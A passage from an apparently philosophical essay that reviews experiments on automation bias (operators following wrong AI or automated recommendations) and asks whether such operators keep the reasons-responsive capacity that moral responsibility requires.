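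With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Negative consultations were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates in them were further from the truth. Reweighing best describes what most of the experts did. They gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, which was reasonable on average but harmful in some cases.

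### Cooperating against your own prediction

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues comes closer to strong automation bias. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, participants played six rounds of a trust game with strangers. They saw how their partner had behaved in earlier rounds, judged what the partner would do next and decided whether to cooperate. In the fourth round, some participants first received advice they were told came from an AI or an expert. Of those who thought their partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% when the AI advised it. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect.

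These participants had recognised the contrary reason, because they had just stated it. They also had little reason to think the AI knew better. The research plan, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), specifies that players would receive advice only once, so that they could not learn from experience whether it was reliable. The AI would base its advice on the partner's previous decisions, which the players could see too.

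Under the payoffs in that plan, a player who invests her money has it tripled, and her partner then either returns half of the total or keeps everything. Investing $10 brings back $15 or nothing, so she gains on average only if the chance that he shares is above two in three. Suppose she thinks the chance is one in ten. A recommendation to invest would have to be 18 times as likely when he is going to share as when he is not to raise her estimate to two in three. An adviser equally good at predicting both would need to be right about 95% of the time. Nothing in the game suggested that the AI was close to that accurate.

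Some participants may have wanted to cooperate anyway and taken the advice as permission. That could explain why they followed it without believing it, but it doesn't so easily explain why the AI's advice had more effect than the expert's. It's also unclear whether the advice changed what they expected. If they came to think their partner would probably cooperate, they reweighed the evidence and gave the AI far too much weight. If they still expected to lose their money and invested it regardless, they failed to act on a reason they recognised. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking participants for a second prediction after the advice and before the decision.

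### Cadets and the general public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. An adviser then made a recommendation, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

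In the easier trials with an AI adviser, cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Participants could check the aircraft against a guide in these easier trials, so they had access to evidence against wrong advice.

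Many members of the public may have had little skill of their own to rely on. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 77% for the cadets. Someone who is close to guessing should follow almost any adviser that does better than chance, and will have some negative consultations as a result. But practice scores did not predict how often people followed wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained after the researchers controlled for those scores. If people had deferred because they knew they were bad at the task, those with poor scores should have deferred more.

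The cadets did respond to one reason for trusting the adviser, which was how thoroughly it had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was still in progress. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Among the public, neither testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, and the groups also differed in other ways, such as when they took the survey (2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets).

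Participants who switched from a correct answer had usually seen something that supported it, although some of the public's correct answers must have been lucky guesses. So most of the cadets' errors probably came from giving the advice too much weight, or from losing confidence in what they had seen once the adviser disagreed, rather than from failing to notice the evidence.

### Complying without believing

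An operator may also follow a recommendation that she doesn't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS, particularly reliable. They preferred to use them anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Doctors in the United States who want to depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, may worry that it will flag them as "overprescribers". Being flagged could damage their reputation or even lead to the loss of their licence.

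A doctor who gives in to this pressure has not deferred to NarxCare, because she doesn't regard its judgement as better than hers. She recognises the reason to prescribe but acts on a competing one, the threat to her career. If the threat disappeared, she would presumably prescribe what she thought best, which would be enough to show that she can react to medical reasons. A doctor who had deferred would keep following the recommendations even then.

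The final decision looks the same whether a person complies or defers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behaviour that can also depend on such things as a wish to save time. The difference between compliance and deference may fade, however. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that institutional incentives can make people less critical over time, so a doctor who at first complies reluctantly may eventually stop forming her own view.

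### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that they should take. When the adviser is an algorithm, researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people may avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms them. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

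Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But this figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is weak evidence of aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also say they can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

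An operator who always overrules the software can be very sensitive to what is on the scan and still be unreceptive to reasons. If the software's record improved from 60% to 99% and she kept overruling it, she would be neglecting a reason about the system, as the loan officer did, though in the opposite direction.

Doctors sometimes accept good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered four questions about the case, consulted the language model GPT-4 after each one and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. On the first question, only 12% initially chose the right answer, which was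 to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

Most of these physicians would have done worse if they had stuck to their first judgement. But the study didn't include planted errors, so we can't tell from it how selective they were. When Goh and colleagues later put the same case to versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, they sometimes got a recommendation for a stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer that 62% of the physicians had chosen on their own.

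## What makes operators more or less likely to notice contrary evidence

In the simulator experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, the automated aid failed to announce six events that showed on the gauges or the map. Students working with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed only 0.18, so the events were easy to see for people who knew that nothing would prompt them.

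Other researchers have kept the machine the same and varied other conditions, such as how much work it takes to disagree with it or whether people have seen it fail.

### The effort of disagreeing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people let more errors through when rejecting a suggestion means extra work. They had 2,784 online workers check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, each shown with the company table it supposedly came from. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the errors. Half the workers only had to say whether a figure was right. The other half also had to enter the correct value when they marked one wrong.

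Workers who had to enter corrections let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. (In a statistical model that controlled for workers' characteristics, accuracy was the same.) The extra work seems to have made people want to be surer before they objected, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias but mentions only the missed errors.

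Police officers must write an additional report to disagree with a VioGén score, which could raise acceptance rates even among officers who study every case.

Checking a recommendation takes effort, as disagreeing with it does. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, say that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. The emissions figures offer some support for this. Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Many workers may not have understood the rules well enough, and they might have done just as badly without a suggestion. We can't tell, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions.

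Workers who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the workers answered the survey on attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect accuracy.

### Accountability and warnings

Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. Accountability for tracking, which meant keeping the aircraft on target, didn't reduce these errors. This makes sense if accountability works by directing attention, since someone who expects to answer for her steering has little reason to look at the gauges.

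Accountability has had less effect in other experiments. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this may have failed because the pilots already did. In *Check the box!* (2023), participants selected job applicants using a dashboard that recommended candidates. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning made people check more of the underlying information, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. Reminding people of their responsibility may do little if they have no particular reason to think the system is wrong.

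A bonus made no difference to workers' accuracy either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. These workers may have thought the bonus was out of reach, or they may already have been doing their best.

The evidence on training is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. *Check the box!* describes another flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who only received prompts to verify it. These findings are compatible if training reduces errors without eliminating them.

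### Seeing the system fail

People may need to see an automated aid fail before they take the possibility of failure seriously. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students used a version of the spacecraft simulator described earlier, with its automated aid.

All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew. In the main session, the aid correctly announced nine faults and then missed one. It announced two more, missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

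| | Only warned that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to catch the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

With only about ten people in each group, these percentages are rough, but the difference at the first fault the aid missed is too large to be likely due to chance. The students who had only received a warning did much better at the second missed fault without any further training, presumably because most of them had discovered that the aid had missed the first.

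However, students who had seen the aid miss faults didn't check its diagnoses any more thoroughly than the others, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. The same research group had found the opposite in an earlier experiment that included wrong diagnoses in training. Those participants checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when it was silent.

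The students had heard that the aid in general could fail, but most of them acted on this only where they had seen it happen. Bahner and colleagues take this to show that operators are good at distinguishing between a system's functions. Two missed alarms are weak evidence about diagnoses that have always been right, but this reading is generous given what the students had heard.

Operators also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Beck and colleagues made the first three emissions figures wrong for half of their workers and correct for the other half, and this had no effect on how well people checked the remaining seven. The workers apparently received no feedback, so someone who accepted the first three wrong figures would have had no reason to be suspicious. Failures that people do notice can have a large influence. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*,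 found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than their good experiences with it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, along with two other ways of making people think, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them a recommendation with an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, though the others may have needed more help.

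Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation should help people who would otherwise not look at the evidence, because they need it to decide. It is less likely to help people who look at the evidence and then defer to the AI. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, some people abandoned correct answers they had given before receiving advice. Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram readers were told to study the films first, but the software still seems to have led them to miss cancers.

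The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial answered first and still improved after consulting GPT-4, although a first decision might make people too stubborn to accept good advice.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations so that people can judge when a recommendation is wrong. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Some also saw which features of the case had influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers then looked at negative consultations.

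The explanations had two opposing effects. They made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But greater transparency also led people to consider the AI more competent and to place more of the responsibility for the decision on it, both of which were associated with more negative consultations. If such effects roughly cancel out, explanations would appear to do nothing in an experiment that compares only error rates. However, Matschak and colleagues controlled only who saw explanations, not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so it is less certain that trust and responsibility caused the extra errors.

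Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues as evidence that explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes make them accept more. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations often fail to improve decisions. Very technical explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, but so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti think it is more promising to get people to verify the output for themselves.

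An explanation can help operators notice contrary evidence if it contains something they can check. Suppose the software labels a spiky nodule benign "because its edges are smooth". The radiologist can look at the edges, see the spikes and reject the label. If the explanation is instead that the nodule closely resembles thousands of benign ones, she has another reason to trust the software but nothing she can easily compare with the scan.

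### Experts and lay participants

Much of this evidence comes from students and online workers, and experts doing familiar work may be harder to mislead. The earlier results for senior radiology residents and West Point cadets support this, but those for experienced mammogram readers and pilots are much less reassuring.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies of AI that recommends a single option disagree about whether domain experts show automation bias. They think such contradictions arise partly because researchers describe their tasks poorly and too rarely test the people who would use the system. They also report that experts depend less on explanations of particular recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data.

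Where experts do better, they may have stronger evidence that the machine is wrong rather than more willingness to contradict it. A sign that is obvious to a senior radiologist may be faint to a trainee, even when both see the same scan with the same wrong label. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by first measuring which signs each person detects reliably without a label, and then adding wrong labels to scans with those signs. If the trainee still accepted the wrong labels more often, the difference would lie in how she responds to labels, not in what she knows about scans.

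The studies of experts are also small, and most last only a few hours. A specialist at work may have used the same software for years and rarely seen it fail. Laboratory results with an unfamiliar system could therefore underestimate how much she relies on the software she uses at work.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that would interrupt an operator before she accepts a recommendation. A reflection machine asks her questions, such as why the system made this recommendation, what else could explain the findings and what it might have overlooked. Haselager and colleagues have developed the idea for medical decision support. A defeater is a signal that the recommendation may be unreliable. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed building defeaters into such systems, distinguish two kinds:

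- An undercutting defeater questions the basis of the recommendation, for example by warning that the scan is blurred.
- A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different conclusion, for example by displaying laboratory results that fit another diagnosis.

Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the operator the contrary evidence. They support both tools mainly with philosophical arguments. They cite research suggesting that reflection tools can strengthen critical thinking, but give no figures on whether people using either tool catch more wrong recommendations.

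Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about an AI's weaknesses, which are close to undercutting defeaters. Participants judged whether reviews were fake, or classified satellite images or birds. Some were told, for example, that the AI was "only 40% accurate" on reviews of fewer than 50 words, or that it confused golf courses with meadows 60% of the time. The warnings helped people identify the AI's failures and also led them to rely on it more where it was accurate.

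This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people noticed more contrary evidence in the reviews. If an AI is right only 40% of the time on a question with two answers, people can do better by always choosing the opposite answer, without reading the review. They would be responding well to a reason to distrust the AI while ignoring the reasons in the review.

Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that operators may learn to click through a reflection machine's questions, and that too many defeaters could overload operators or lead them to ignore the signals. They suggest that reflection machines should ask unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator has said. They accept that both tools are unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide.

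An operator might also come to rely on a reflection machine as uncritically as on the original system. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited, because a reflection machine asks questions rather than stating facts. Yet they also say it could point out inconsistent data or an unusual patient. An operator who gets used to such help may take its absence as a sign that the data are consistent and the patient is typical. They could make the same mistake when no defeater appears, so either tool could cause new omission errors.

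Bengio and colleagues mention a simpler proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on an AI system. The experiments by Bahner and colleagues suggest that such drills could work if staff learn what they missed. A drill would probably need to include both wrong recommendations and missing alerts, because people who had experienced one kind of failure did not become more careful about the other.

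### Working without the AI again

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or days. Over months, a person who relies on a machine might also become worse at the task itself. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres started using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and after it arrived. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a drop of 6%, but that is the difference in percentage points.

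There are good reasons not to conclude that the doctors had lost skill. The patients examined before and after the AI's introduction were different people, and they weren't randomly assigned to be examined with or without it. If patients more likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI, the detection rate among the others would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled. The study had no comparison group of doctors who continued without the AI, so a heavier workload or some other change at the centres could also explain the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

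Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched for them less patiently. Someone who is used to a box appearing around anything suspicious might move on too soon when the boxes are switched off.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) had the comparison group that the colonoscopy study lacked. It divided 78 professional video annotators into three equal groups. One worked without AI, another with a "restrained" AI that made fewer false marks but missed more, and the third with a "zealous" AI that did the reverse. All three groups then worked without AI. Having used the restrained AI had a negative effect on annotators' unaided work. A general change in working conditions can't easily explain this, because one group had never used the AI. But the annotators could have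 gotten into the habit of searching less rather than lost skill.

Using an automated aid doesn't always erode operators' diagnostic skill. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first spacecraft experiment kept theirs, though they had used the aid for only a few hours.

### Telling an unused capacity from a weakened one

The students in Bahner and colleagues' study are the clearest evidence that people can have an ability and not use it. Most of those who had only been warned failed to catch the first fault that the aid missed, but most caught the second. They can't have learned to read the instruments between the two faults, so they must have been able to detect such faults all along. The hiring experiment suggests the same, since a short warning was enough to make people check more.

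If any emissions workers never understood the reporting rules, a warning would not have helped them, but they also had not lost anything by using AI.

The declines among doctors and annotators are harder to classify, because poor performance without the machine could come from a weaker skill or from a habit of waiting for prompts. Researchers could distinguish these by testing people again after a warning, and then after a period of practice without the machine:

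| Explanation for poor unaided performance | After a warning | After practice without the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of waiting for prompts | Improves at once | Little further improvement |
| A weakened skill | Little improvement | Improves gradually |
| A skill never learned | Little improvement | Little improvement without teaching |

If the Polish doctors' detection rate had returned to 28% on the day they saw their results, their ability to recognise adenomas would have been intact. A recovery that took months of unaided work would be much stronger evidence that this ability had weakened, which greatly affects whether they could have responded to what was on the screen.

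## Lost capacity or unused capacity: the argument from automation bias

Whether an operator has lost an ability or just isn't using it matters on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because guidance control depends on what a person's way of deciding is capable of. Anyone who thinks the experiments on automation bias show a loss of control needs an argument that gets from people's errors to their capacities, such as this one:

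1. When a recommendation is wrong, many operators miss sufficient contrary reasons that they recognise when they work unaided.
2. A mechanism that fails in this way is not regularly receptive to reasons.
3. Guidance control requires regular receptivity.
4. So these operators lack guidance control of the decisions they make on wrong recommendations.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is startling. It puts the radiologist who relied on a "benign" label when she discharged her patient in the same position as a driver who swerves because of a sneeze.

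### Do people miss what they would otherwise see?

The first premise requires evidence that people recognise the contrary reason when they work alone, and two experiments provide it. In Manzey and colleagues' first spacecraft experiment, 18 of the 42 students with the aid made the error, compared with about three expected at the error rate of the group without it. In Skitka's simulator experiment, students missed more than ten times as many events when an aid failed to report them as when they had no aid. In both experiments the readings clearly contradicted the aid, so people almost certainly had sufficient reason not to rely on it.

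The prescribing experiment fits the premise less well than it first appears. Students left out a safe medicine far more often after a false alert than without one, but the students without an alert had nothing to overrule. The fact that they prescribed the medicine doesn't show that they had recognised the relevant fact in the drug reference.

In other studies, the contrary reason may not have been sufficient, since it can be sensible to defer to software that is more reliable than you are. Other people recognised the reason but followed the machine anyway, as some players in the trust game may have done. This is a failure of reactivity, and Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity that the argument doesn't apply to these people. So the first premise is true of some operators, but fewer than the headline error rates imply.

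The third premise follows from Fischer and Ravizza's definition, so anyone who accepts their theory should accept it. But the definition only sets a minimum. Coates and Swenson, who think that responsibility comes in degrees above that minimum, could draw a weaker conclusion from the same experiments, namely that an operator facing a wrong label has less control than she would have without it. This requires only that the label makes her less receptive, even if she stays above the minimum.

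Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise, which moves from a pattern of failures to a missing capacity.

### Situationism

Philosophers have had much the same argument about a different set of experiments. Situationism is the view that features of a situation sway people's conduct far more than we expect, including trivial features that have no bearing on what they ought to do. *Responsibility and Situationism* describes a study in which someone wearing a cast dropped a stack of books while getting out of a car. With normal background noise, 80% of people stopped to help, but only 16% did when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. Philosophers such as John Doris first used findings like this to question whether people have stable characters. More recently, some have used them to question whether people are responsible for what they do.

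The closest parallel to automation bias is an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, which Brink (2014) describes in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others answer. The others were working for him, and after a few correct answers they all began to give the same obviously wrong ones. Under this pressure, 75% of people gave at least one wrong answer, compared with only one person in 35 without it. The lines were in full view, like the gauges in Skitka's simulator, and the group's early correct answers gave people some reason to trust it, just as a run of correct diagnoses gives operators some reason to trust an automated aid.

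People often act for bad reasons, and we still hold them responsible. The philosopher Dana Nelkin (2005) worried that the people in these experiments "seem stuck doing so", which makes it doubtful whether they can act for good reasons at all. In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, Vargas (2013) regards the threat to responsibility as genuine and thinks we can answer most of it only by giving up several familiar assumptions about responsible agency.

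The parallel with automation bias is imperfect because a label from good software is a reason to think that a nodule is benign, whereas the noise of a lawnmower is no reason to leave someone's books on the ground. An operator who follows a wrong label gives too much weight to real evidence, so her mistake is easier to understand than that of someone who is less helpful near a lawnmower. But she is also supposed to judge the nodule herself, and may not do so once the label has given her an answer.

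### The reply from retained capacity

The usual reply to Nelkin's worry is that failing to use a capacity doesn't show that you lack it. Brink, Herdova and Kearns, and McKenna and Warmke all defend versions of it. Brink explains the reply as a difference between performance and competence. One of his examples, from the philosopher John Austin, is a putt that a golfer missed but could have made. The miss is a performance error if the golfer had the skill and a competence error if he lacked it. Brink thinks we excuse people for lacking a capacity but not for failing to use one properly.

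To find out whether the golfer could have made the putt, we have to ask what he would have done in slightly different conditions, since in exactly the same ones he might miss every time. Brink says that the differences should be "familiar and modest". Knowing that the golfer would have succeeded if he had first become as good as Tiger Woods proves nothing. A single success proves little, because bad golfers occasionally make lucky putts. Someone with the capacity should succeed regularly.

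Researchers can rarely test one person in all these conditions, so Brink uses other people's behaviour as evidence, unless there is reason to think the person is unusual. In the version of Milgram's experiment he uses as a baseline, 62.5% of participants gave the maximum shock. This fell to 30% when they had to put the victim's hand on the electric plate, and to 20% when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions remotely. When participants chose the severity themselves, 95% refused to go beyond the point where the victim protested. Brink concludes that most people, including those who gave the shocks, have the capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons for compassion.

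McKenna and Warmke (2017), in *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, call their position "pessimistic realism". They think people are generally still free and responsible, though the experiments are unflattering. A situation may interfere with how people use their capacities, or slightly narrow the range of reasons they can respond to, while leaving them above the threshold for responsibility. Warmke adds that we should perhaps soften our blame once we know how easily situations affect people.

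On this view, the second premise is false. The radiologist who overlooked the spikes made a performance error, and her way of reading scans could still be regularly receptive. That doesn't make her blameworthy, since she may have another kind of excuse. Nelkin suggested to Warmke that the experiments might show people innocently fail to notice things more often than we thought. If so, people would be responsible less often than we assume, even with their capacities intact.

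Brink also accepts that some situations impair competence. Soldiers in battle often have to make split-second decisions while exhausted and surrounded by noise, after training that discourages independent judgement. He thinks these conditions can excuse them fully or in part, though not for obeying a manifestly illegal order, such as one to execute prisoners. Operators of a missile system such as Patriot may sometimes be closer to these soldiers than to a radiologist in a quiet reading room.

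### Would the operator notice something glaring?

Warmke uses extreme cases to test whether people have kept a capacity. He asks whether the hurried seminary students would have walked past someone with an axe in their skull. If they would have stopped, the hurry had not made them unable to recognise a reason to help. Similarly, most of us would expect the radiologist to object to "benign" on a scan that showed a large mass eating into a rib.

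The experiments offer some support for this expectation. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most of the emissions figures with wrong digits, even though the screen attributed them to an AI. In Skitka's simulator, about three-quarters of the students resisted at least one wrong recommendation while the aid was still running.

But few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so we can't assume that operators always notice when something is badly wrong.

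Noticing a glaring problem is also limited evidence that an operator has kept the relevant capacity. A student who resisted one wrong recommendation out of six fell far short of the regular success that Brink looks for. An operator who would respond only to a catastrophe may have kept some capacity, but not the one her job requires. She resembles Coates and Swenson's Marcia, who would have left her flat for a fire but for little else. Like Tony with his blind spot, a radiologist might notice a damaged rib whatever the label, yet be unable to see spikes as a warning when the label is "benign".

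### How many failures can we excuse?

Warmke defends the reply that people retain capacities they fail to use, but he finds it unconvincing when failures become very common. If trivial features of situations constantly led people to ignore good reasons while their underlying capacities stayed intact, he thinks that at a certain point it "strains credulity" to keep calling them responsive to reasons. He also imagines someone secretly giving him a drug that makes him much less attentive to others for half an hour. He still has his usual capacities in an ordinary sense, but the drug might well excuse him. An operator whose employer gave her software that dulled her attention could offer a similar excuse, at least until she knew about the effect.

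How many failures are too many depends on which cases we count them against. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 1,000 scans with software that wrongly labels ten cancers benign. She misses eight of those ten and reads every other scan correctly. Her error rate is 0.8% across all the scans, which looks like an occasional lapse by a very good reader, but it is 80% on the cancers the software got wrong, which looks much more like an inability.

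In *Situationism, capacities and culpability*, Piovarchy (2022) criticises several of the usual ways of deciding whether someone's capacity to avoid wrongdoing was reduced: by what the person would have done in other circumstances, by how understandable the behaviour was and by how often people do wrong. His criticism is a problem for the study of automation bias, where most of the evidence is error rates for groups.

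Individual cases are also hard to judge afterwards. Isserow (2024) observes in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* that pressures such as a looming deadline can partly excuse people, but we are bad at detecting these pressures in others. A committee that knows a patient had cancer will see the spikes immediately, but it may not think to ask what label was on the radiologist's screen or how many scans she still had to read.

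### What to hold fixed

To choose between 0.8% and 80%, we have to know which scans count. Sartorio (2018) argues in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons* that this is a problem for the reply from retained capacity. As Warmke explains it, we can't judge a hurried student by asking what he would have done with plenty of time, because we want to know whether he was responsible given that he was in a hurry. But if we hold everything fixed, we learn nothing about how he responds to other reasons. Sartorio says we need a principled way to decide which features of the situation to hold fixed and which to vary.

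The nodule example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that a radiologist recognises signs of cancer at these rates:

| What the scan shows | No recommendation | Labelled "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| A nodule with spiculated edges | 85% | 15% |
| The same nodule, doubled in size since last year | 95% | 15% |
| A large mass eating into a rib | 100% | 20% |

We reach opposite verdicts on the same discharge depending on whether we keep the recommendation. Without it, she recognises most signs and does better as they become more serious, so she is regularly receptive and discharging the patient was a performance error. With it, she misses at least four out of five cancers however obvious they are, so the second premise is true of her.

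Fischer and Ravizza would hold fixed the kind of mechanism she used, but their definition doesn't specify how to describe it. Both "reading a scan" and "reading a scan that the software had called benign" accurately describe what she did.

There is a good case for keeping the label, because it played a part in the decision, unlike the idle chip in Jones's brain. Coates and Swenson also keep Marcia's depression in place when they assess her, asking what her depressed reasoning would have led her to do rather than what she would have done if she had been well.

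Fischer and Ravizza's test also concerns how people respond to sufficient reasons against what they did. The natural way to apply it is to add such reasons and keep the ones that favoured the action. To learn whether a concertgoer responds to prices, for example, we imagine a more expensive ticket and assume she still likes music. The label was one of the radiologist's reasons for discharging the patient, so if we remove it, we don't learn whether the evidence on the scan could have outweighed it.

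But we can't hold fixed everything that contributed to the error. Perhaps she was tired, the phone had just rung and her eyes landed on the wrong side of the nodule. If none of that changes, she will probably miss the spikes every time. A reasonable compromise is to keep the label and any settled habit of relying on it, and to vary the scan and passing details such as the phone call. Some cases will still be unclear, since a heavy workload might be temporary in one department and permanent in another.

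With the label held fixed, the argument succeeds against the radiologist in the table, but not against a colleague who also misses most spikes under a "benign" label yet usually notices when a nodule has doubled in size. The experiments haven't established how many operators are like each of them. The emissions study gives some reason to think many people would notice stronger evidence, but it reports group results, not how each worker responded as errors became more obvious.

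### Three other ways to judge an operator

Vargas, Sartorio and another philosopher, Nicole Vincent, have each proposed a different test.

Vargas includes the person's circumstances in his account. On his account, people were able to respond to a reason if they would have done so in a suitable proportion of situations relevantly like the one they were in. For a hurried student, those are other situations in which he is in a hurry, and for the radiologist, they are presumably other scans with a reassuring label. As Herdova and Kearns point out, a situation can undermine someone's agency more easily on this account than on Fischer and Ravizza's.

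Vargas still has to say which situations are similar enough and what proportion is suitable. He thinks the point of praise and blame is to make people better at responding to moral considerations, so he can choose whatever standard serves that purpose. But then we might have to know whether blaming operators does any good before we could say whether they had the capacity to do better.

In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Sartorio holds that whether someone acts freely depends entirely on the actual causes of the action, not on what they would have done in other scenarios. These causes can include the absence of a reason. If you drink coffee partly because nobody has offered you £100 not to, you are sensitive to that kind of reason. Similarly, the radiologist may have discharged her patient partly because the nodule had not grown. If so, she was sensitive to growth, though she missed the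 spikes. If she relied only on the label, she was not sensitive to anything on the scan.

Sartorio's view is appealing partly because a capacity someone didn't use doesn't seem to explain what they did. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* identifies this as the root of her objection to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. The objection is awkward for Fischer because he himself holds that facts are irrelevant to responsibility if they don't help to explain the action. If the radiologist's ability to recognise spikes had no influence on the discharge, Fischer needs to explain why it matters that she had it.

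Vincent keeps the idea of a reasons-responsive mechanism but tests it against the person's own history, asking whether the mechanism responds to reasons often enough over time in the actual world. An operator who makes mistakes but then improves would count as more responsive than one who keeps repeating them.

The three tests treat different operators differently:

| | One error in a long, good record | Two years of accepting wrong labels without learning of the errors | Can no longer recognise the signs, even without a label |
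|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas | Probably had the capacity | Probably lacked it | Lacked it |
| Sartorio | Depends on what caused that decision | Depends on what caused each decision | Not sensitive to those signs, but perhaps to others |
| Vincent | Responsive | Not responsive so far | Depends on the span of time and whether she relearns |

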